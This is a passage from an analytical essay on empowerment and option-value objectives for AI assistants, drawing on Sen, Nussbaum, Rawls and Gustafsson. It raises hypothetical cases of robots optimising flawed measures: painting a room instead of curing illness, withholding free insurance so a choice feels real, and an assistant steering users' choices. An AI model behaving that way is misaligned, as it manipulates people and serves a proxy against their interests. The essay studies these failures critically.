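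Carter wanted to compare how free people are, and a measure that works for that can still be a bad instruction for a machine. Governments do not usually ban religion and then open up millions of trivial movements to compensate, but a robot maximising the physical range of someone's actions might. Similarly, a robot maximising capacity would give a person a board of useless switches and block the way to every goal.

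### Where the judgement enters the AI measures

Designers make some of the decisions about which options count when they choose how to describe the state of the world. Many of the assistants researchers have trained track the positions of people and objects. A conversation can go well or badly without anyone moving, so an assistant that tracks only positions is not rewarded for helping with it.

The theorem linking effective empowerment to reward depends on a similar decision, because it assumes that every way of dividing a person's reward budget among the states is equally likely. Suppose a model has one state for being cured and eight for being ill in a bedroom of a particular shade. On average, the cured state gets one ninth of the budget, or 0.11, while the person's favourite among the eight shades gets 0.30. A robot serving the average person in this population would therefore paint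 the bedroom instead of curing the illness. If the designer merged the eight shades into one state, being ill and being cured would get 0.5 each on average, but it is still implausible that people value the two equally.

Goal-attainment power depends on judgements about which goals to list and whether to count them all equally. Counting them equally favours whatever the list divides most finely. For example, a paint company that helped write the list could make its products look more empowering by adding shades to it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list could lead to distortion and manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader.

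Their suggested remedy is to drop the separate list and treat every state as a possible goal, but then whoever defines the states makes the decision instead. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had themselves argued against treating single states as goals, because states are implausibly specific and the measure would behave badly when someone refined the world model. If a better camera let the robot distinguish sixteen shades instead of eight, the paint would count for one more bit, even if the person could not see the difference.

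Rules that check each goal separately are less sensitive to how the list divides goals. Under non-obstruction, listing a goal twice has no effect, because the assistant passes or fails both checks together. But the rule doesn't protect goals missing from the list, and it doesn't favor either the paint or the medicine, since neither errand makes any goal harder to achieve.

### The capability approach

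Sen's own alternative, the *capability approach*, measures how well people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. Capabilities are the real freedoms people have to achieve things they value "and have reason to value". The last phrase makes judgement an explicit part of the definition, since a person might value something without having reason to.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further and published a list of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, affiliation with others, play, and control over one's environment. She argued that governments should bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and that plenty of one does not make up for too little of another. On this view, having more paint shades to choose from would not compensate an ill person for lacking a medicine, however many shades there were. Sen declined to endorse a fixed list and wanted the public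 to debate which capabilities matter.

London and Heidari (2024) apply the approach to AI in *Beneficent Intelligence*. They hold that an AI system gives people a meaningful benefit when it upholds their fundamental rights and improves their ability to advance their life plans and well-being. They contrast this with paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination.

Heitzig and Potham also took inspiration from the capability approach, but they wanted a measure that a robot could compute mostly from the structure of its world model. They object that London and Heidari's version requires a deep understanding of meaning, and that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile. Both points are true, but their own robot needs a list of goals, which is difficult to compile for the same reasons. An open list has the advantage that anyone can check whether health is on it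 and argue for adding something else, whereas people would have to find a judgement built into a world model before they could dispute it.

Even an open list may seem to impose its author's values on people who live differently. Nussbaum replies that the list protects opportunities and leaves people free not to use them, so someone who fasts still has the capability to be well fed. This reply works better for food than for a robot's time, because a robot that spends the day securing an opportunity its user will never take cannot spend that day on the palindromes.

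### Rough lists and lists learned from language

A rough list of goals may be good enough. Power is measured on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the number of variants of a goal adds at most 1 bit. Any sensible list would also favour unlocking a door that nobody wants locked. Governments already use rough lists. The United Nations' Human Development Index, to which Sen contributed, covers only health, education and income.

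But the errors can be much larger than a factor of two. A paint chart with 1,000 shades provides about 10 bits, while the medicine provides 1. A robot that searches thousands of possible actions for the highest score will also tend to find those its list overvalues, which is the danger of optimising any incomplete objective.

Designers could use rough lists more safely by writing several and having the robot act on its own only when the lists agree. In Arrow's method, one menu scores at least as high as another under every assignment of probabilities exactly when its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference. Few real choices would pass this test, but a handful of sensible lists would agree more often, and the robot could ask the person when the lists disagree.

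Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the possible goals from the way language models represent human goals. Training these models mostly requires statistical data about people in general, so the robot would not need data about its own user's goals. People tend to name the differences they care about, which makes human writing a reasonable place to look. But they also name thousands of paint colours, and they probably write more about decorating than about fire exits. Counting the goals that a language model can distinguish would therefore repeat the mistake of counting trivial differences as much as important ones.

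Heitzig and Potham also suggest that a robot could weight each goal by the probability that the person has it. This would stop rarely wanted variants from dominating the sum, but it wouldn't account for how important each goal is. Someone may be far more likely to want a new bedroom colour this year than to need an emergency exit, yet have much more to lose if the exit is blocked.

A designer could instead use a language model to estimate which differences matter most to people. The model would probably rank the medicine above the paint, but that ranking would be a value judgement learned from human writing, and could reflect the writers' biases. The robot would then be judging options as well as counting them, though this is a more modest judgement than deciding what is best for someone. Ranking access to treatment above a choice of white paints does not require deciding whether a particular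 person should take the medicine.

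## Whether the objective makes sense when nobody knows the good

Ranking medical treatment above a choice of white paints takes some knowledge of what matters to people. The second-best argument assumes that the designer has too little of this knowledge to choose outcomes well, and that the principal has more. But the principal may know no more than the designer. This is the case of equal ignorance, which can mean at least three things:

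- The designer and the principal have the same evidence about what would suit the principal.
- The principal knows what they want, but nobody knows what is good.
- The designer has no view of value at all, not even on whether it matters that people can choose.

### When both have the same evidence

In the earlier example, one outcome is worth 10 to the person, the other is worth 0, and A is the valued one with probability 0.6. A person who knows only this will choose A and be right 60% of the time. Offering both outcomes and imposing A are both worth 6 on average, so imposing A is better if choosing takes any time or effort. The second-best argument fails here because it depends on the person being the better judge.

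The tie often disappears over time. Someone who has never lived in either of two cities may have no idea which would suit them, but will know much more after a month in each. If, before choosing, the person will learn enough to be right 90% of the time, offering the choice is worth 9 before subtracting any burden of choosing, and the extra 3 is option value.

The result also depends on who learns. In this table, the person loses 1 by choosing, and anyone who learns is right 90% of the time.

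| What the designer does | Nobody learns | Only the person learns | Both learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposes A today | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Keeps both open and lets the person choose tomorrow | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Keeps both open and chooses for the person tomorrow | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Option value only partly supports an empowerment objective. If later evidence may show which of two outcomes is better, that is a reason to keep both available, but it isn't a reason to let the person choose between them. If the evidence also reaches the designer, the designer can wait for it and then impose the better outcome. To justify leaving the choice to the person, the designer has to assume that the person will learn things the designer can't. That is plausible for how it feels to live in a city, but less plausible for whether a lump is cancerous.

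### What option value requires

Economists developed the idea of option value for decisions about nature. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that someone who expects to learn more has a reason to put off an irreversible decision, even if waiting has drawbacks.

The simplest version appears in Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The owner of some land can preserve it or develop it, now or later, and development is permanent. Let $\theta$ stand for what the owner does not yet know, and let $B_P(\theta)$ and $B_D(\theta)$ be the later benefits of preserved and developed land. The option value of preserving the land for now is

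$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{B_P(\theta),\, B_D(\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{\mathbb{E}[B_P(\theta)],\, \mathbb{E}[B_D(\theta)]\big\}.$$

The first term is the value the owner can expect if they learn $\theta$ before picking the better use, and the second is the value they can expect if they pick now, based on the averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns $\theta$ can still make the choice they would have made without it. The difference doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

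The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it does not, and clearing it later for farmland is worth 140. Suppose that the two cases are equally likely and that clearing the forest today is worth 200. An owner who has to commit today will clear it, because preserving it is worth 190 on average. An owner who can wait to find out will preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, which is worth 230 on average. The option value is the difference between 230 and 200, or 30. If waiting would reveal nothing, the owner should clear the forest today.

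For an assistant that keeps a person's options open, the argument has three conditions.

**The person will learn something.** The person may be uncertain about their own future tastes, as in Kreps's model. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that such uncertainty can be a powerful reason for conservation, and that under certain conditions it has the same effect as discounting future benefits less. But if someone's preferences merely drift, their later choice is no better informed than their earlier one, and keeping options open for it makes sense only if satisfying the later preferences matters.

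*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Waiting to decide can also close options. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where acting early commits money that cannot be recovered and acting late allows warming that cannot be reversed. Similarly, someone who is 40 and undecided about having a child may lose the option by waiting. An assistant therefore has to compare the options a delay would preserve with those it would close.

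Keeping options open can mean committing more. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, discuss a firm that buys machinery now and hires workers after it learns the price of its product. Depending on how easily workers can replace machines, the prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy more machinery, even though it can't sell any of it later. They argue that buying more can still be a way of staying flexible. Similarly, a person who wants to find out whether they like playing the piano may have to buy one.

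**The assistant does not corrupt the learning.** A user whose recommender shows only thrillers will learn little about comedies. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that the less confident a system is about a person's preferences, the more it should do to preserve their options. It adds that the system has to consider how its actions affect the person's beliefs and preferences, as well as what the person can do in the outside world.

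Suppose an assistant talks a share $m$ of its users into choosing B, regardless of what they would otherwise have learned. These users choose correctly 40% of the time, and the rest do so 90% of the time. After subtracting 1 for having to choose, offering both outcomes is worth $8 - 5m$ on average. If $m$ is above 40%, users would do better with an assistant that imposed A.

### When people know what they want but not what is good

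On some theories, what is good for a person is getting what they want, perhaps after some reflection. If so, someone who knows what they want also knows what is good for them. The second kind of equal ignorance can therefore arise only if people can want things that are not good for them.

Suppose either A or B is good for each person, with a 0.6 probability that it is A. The good option is worth 10 and the other is worth 0. Half of all people want A and half want B, regardless of which is good for them. If the designer offers both, the people who choose A get 6 on average and those who choose B get 4, so the average is 5. If the designer imposes A, the average is 6. Offering both is worse, even though everyone gets what they want and choosing takes no time or effort.

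The designer can rescue the argument by assuming that getting what one wants has some value $s$ of its own. Offering is then worth $5 + s$, and imposing A is worth $6 + s/2$ because only half of the people wanted it. Offering is better if $s$ is more than 2.

The designer could instead assume that people's wants are evidence of what is good for them. If people want the good outcome more than 60% of the time, offering is better. The evidence can be reliable even if nobody understands why. For example, hunger led people to food long before anyone knew about nutrition. But hunger also leads people to eat too much sugar, and they know this is a mistake only because they learned about health in other ways. Without some independent knowledge of the good, nobody can check how reliable wants are.

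Hayek thought competition between ways of life would test them. He imagined a civilisation that allowed only actions supported by the best available knowledge. It might avoid every disappointment and then stagnate, because nobody would have a reason to learn anything new. This is a good argument against letting one AI system's estimate of the good govern everybody.

But competition is a poor test of values. Hayek expected groups with the "wrong" beliefs to decline, but a group with better values can also decline because another group conquers it. He warned against inferring what people ought to value from the fact that their values evolved. His confidence in freedom rested on a belief that it would "release more forces for the good than for the bad." That belief is plausible, but someone who knew nothing about the good would have no grounds for it.

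### Options that a person can ignore

Another defence appeals to *dominance*. If a person can ignore any option they don't want, adding options cannot leave them worse off, and it does some good if they want one of the new options. *Dworkin on Choice*, notes for a Pomona College philosophy class, explains this argument.

When the designer and the person have the same evidence, the designer can usefully deliver A by default and leave B available. Someone who never thinks about the choice gets A, which is worth 6, without the effort of choosing. Someone who later learns that B suits them better can switch. The designer still has to spend resources keeping B available, but no longer has to make everyone choose.

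The defence depends on the premise that an option does no harm if it is ignored, which the philosopher Gerald Dworkin disputed. One reason to doubt it is that an option can change how other people behave. A robber has little reason to threaten a shop assistant who can't open the safe. If the shop assistant learns the combination, they are in more danger, even if they never use it. An AI system that gave its user access to an employer's bank accounts could put the user in similar danger.

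In Newcomb's problem, a very accurate predictor puts money in box B only if it expects the person not to take box A as well. *Harmful Options* holds that an ideally rational agent should not regret gaining the option to take both boxes. That may be true of an agent that would leave box A alone, if the predictor knows it would. The shop assistant can be just as determined never to open the safe, but the robber doesn't know this.

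The dominance argument also doesn't help when what people want may be bad for them. Someone who gains the option of buying cigarettes can do at least as well by their own preferences but may end up with a worse life. The argument also covers only adding options, whereas an assistant often has to close some options to open others.

### Goods that suit almost any plan

The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own place in it or what they valued in life. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that they could still choose sensibly, because they would all want certain *primary goods*. These include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which are useful for almost any plan of life. A designer who doesn't know what users value seems to be in a similar position.

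This defence is meant for cases where people have aims and nobody knows which aims are good. It works only if everyone, whatever their aims, would prefer more of the primary goods to less. Cannell assumes something similar in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* when he asks who would not want more wealth, health and power, apart from people influenced by "culture specific social stigmas." But what he calls a stigma may be someone's considered view of how to live.

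Kis (2002) argues in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the veil requires primary goods to be neutral between people's preferences but cannot ensure that they are. Hiding people's aims from them does not make a list of goods equally useful for every aim, so whoever writes the list needs to know something about the aims it is supposed to serve.

One reply is that people can refuse goods they don't want, as a monk who has taken a vow of poverty can give away his income. But someone who wants to live in a village where neighbours depend on each other cannot achieve this by refusing wealth. If an AI system makes all the neighbours rich enough to manage alone, the village may lose that way of life. In his later work, Rawls based his list of primary goods on what people need as free and equal citizens, which is a reasonable basis but an openly moral one.

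### Whether choosing has value in itself

Choosing might also be good for its own sake. If it has a value of $v$ apart from the outcome, offering both outcomes to a person with the same evidence as the designer is worth $6 + v - c$, where $c$ is the burden of choosing. Offering both is better if $v$ is greater than $c$. The same premise can help justify offering a choice when nobody knows which outcomes are good, as long as the designer knows that choosing is good.

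Amartya Sen compared two starving people, one who has no food and one who has food but is fasting for religious reasons. He thought the second person was better off because they could have eaten. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* suggests instead that freedom makes valuable actions possible but adds no value of its own. On this view, the freedom to eat would matter because a religious fast may be valuable, and a person can fast only if they could have eaten.

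A more serious objection comes from Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. He considers three options: buying insurance, going without it, and getting the same insurance free. Rational people can disagree about whether to buy it, but they would all prefer to get it free. If choice is valuable in itself, he argues, five principles should hold:

1. Being able to choose between two options that rational people rank differently is more valuable than having only one of them.
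2. Adding options that every rational person would consider worse than one already available does not make the choice more valuable.
3. Adding options never makes the choice less valuable.
4. Having only one option is not a choice, so no such situation offers more valuable freedom than another.
5. If one set of options offers at least as valuable a choice as a second, and the second at least as valuable a choice as a third, the first offers at least as valuable a choice as the third.

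These principles contradict each other. The second and third imply that having all three insurance options (free, paid or none) is exactly as valuable a choice as having only the free insurance. The third implies that having all three is at least as valuable a choice as being able to buy insurance or go without. The first implies that being able to buy or go without is a more valuable choice than being forced to buy. So being forced to take free insurance offers more valuable freedom than being forced to buy it, which the fourth principle rules out.

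Gustafsson concludes that choice has no value in itself, although it may lead to better outcomes. Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the principles. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would reject the second, because a person with ten options can be responsible for turning down nine of them. Gustafsson replies that an employer who offered an employee a range of lower salaries would give her many more options to turn down without giving her anything of value.

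Rejecting the third principle would have a worse result for an AI system. A choice between buying insurance and going without could then be more valuable than the same choice with free insurance added, because free insurance makes the decision trivial. A robot that maximised the value of choice would have a reason to withhold the free insurance so that the person had to make a real decision.

The political philosopher Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden, who proved a similar result, thought the contradiction arose from mixing two ideas. The first is that options are valuable because they can satisfy different reasonable preferences, and the second is that making significant decisions is valuable. Gustafsson answers that the contradiction returns if both ideas contribute to a single overall value. A designer could avoid it by using only one idea, but would have to decide which. The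 first gives a robot no reason to withhold the free insurance, but the second might.

### Whether the designer has the right to decide

The defences so far concern what is good for the person. Another possible defence is that the designer should not impose an outcome because the decision does not belong to the designer. Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, includes a reason of this kind, *reciprocity*, among five that liberals give for why a state should remain neutral between its citizens' values. Reciprocity holds that it is illegitimate to force people to submit for reasons they reasonably reject, when one does not accept such treatment oneself. The other four reasons are that the state may be mistaken, that people's beliefs about value need testing, that society benefits from experiments in living, and that acting on one's own values is part of a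 good life.

Reciprocity applies regardless of who knows more. If the designer and the person have the same evidence, the designer should still offer the choice, even if choosing lowers what the person gets on average from 6 to 5. The same applies when nobody knows what is good, since equal ignorance gives no one authority over anyone else. The reason would still hold if the designer knew everything, which fits the view in Econlib that the case for freedom does not rest on ignorance alone.

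The premise is that imposing an outcome on a person would be a kind of coercion they have not accepted. This premise is easier to defend for a government system that nobody can avoid than for an assistant that people buy and can switch off. A user who says "you choose" has permitted the assistant to make at least that choice.

Not imposing outcomes on people is also different from expanding their options. A robot that does nothing imposes nothing, so legitimacy alone gives it no reason to install a ramp or unlock a door. Legitimacy can even count against expanding options, because an AI system that made a whole village richer without asking would have decided something important for the villagers. Legitimacy therefore supports asking people and respecting their refusals more clearly than it supports maximising any measure of their power.

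### Whether "options are good" is itself a claim about the good

The remaining case is a designer with no view about what is good. An empowerment objective rests on the claim that it is better for people to have more options, or at least not to lose those they have. This is a claim about what is good, so this designer has no reason to accept it. Justifying the objective only on the grounds that nobody knows anything about value therefore seems self-defeating.

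The objection is correct about complete ignorance, which gives a designer no reason to prefer offering a choice to imposing an outcome. If the designer thinks offering the choice is equally likely to be worth 3 units more or 3 units less, the expected difference is zero. The same is true of any other action, including doing nothing, so complete ignorance does not favour caution either. The designer cannot appeal to legitimacy, because a view about legitimacy is a moral view and this designer has none.

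Few people who propose empowerment objectives claim to know nothing about what is good. Heitzig and Potham open their 2026 paper with a duty to empower others, especially those with little power, and say this duty can be defended by appealing to consequences, duties or virtues. Their decision to count every goal on the list equally is also a value judgement.

A defender can reply that a minimal commitment requires much less than full knowledge of the good. Someone may not know whether a person should become a teacher or an engineer, but still be confident that the person should be able to find out. Garnett's distinction between two levels of neutrality explains why this is consistent. *First-level* neutrality means not taking sides between people's values. *Second-level* neutrality means that the reason for not taking sides is itself neutral. A designer can accept the first without the second,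 for example by refusing to rank careers because they believe people should choose their own.

But a weak commitment gives only weak support. Let $p$ be the designer's confidence that offering a choice is worth 3 more than imposing an outcome, with the remaining probability on its being worth 3 less. The expected gain from offering is

$$3p - 3(1-p) = 3(2p - 1).$$

At 51% confidence that choice matters, the gain from offering a choice is 0.06, so imposing would be better if offering the choice did 0.1 of harm. At 75% confidence, the gain is 1.5. A designer who only slightly favours the view that choice matters should therefore offer choices only when doing so does almost no harm.

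It is also hard to explain why a designer should assume that having more options is good but assume nothing else about what is good. Most people are at least as sure that severe pain is bad as they are that having more options is good. A designer who relies on the second belief can hardly refuse to rely on the first on the grounds that nobody knows what is good. Garnett quotes the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who accepts that people sometimes misjudge which freedoms matter but points out that their judgements are very often correct. The possibility of error is a reason to make such judgements cautiously, but it does not justify avoiding them altogether.

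Garnett describes a moderate position, held by many liberals, that gives extra weight to freedoms they have good reason to think important but also values a range of other options in case they are wrong. For example, if someone is sure that a blue car is the best way to travel, also having the option of a train protects them better against a mistake than having the option of a red car.

An assistant designed along these lines would treat a few things, such as relief from severe pain, as good in themselves, and would protect and expand people's options where it was less clear what was good. It would have a reason to offer someone a medicine that stopped their pain, even if the medicine didn't enable them to do anything new, and it could still let them decide whether to take it.
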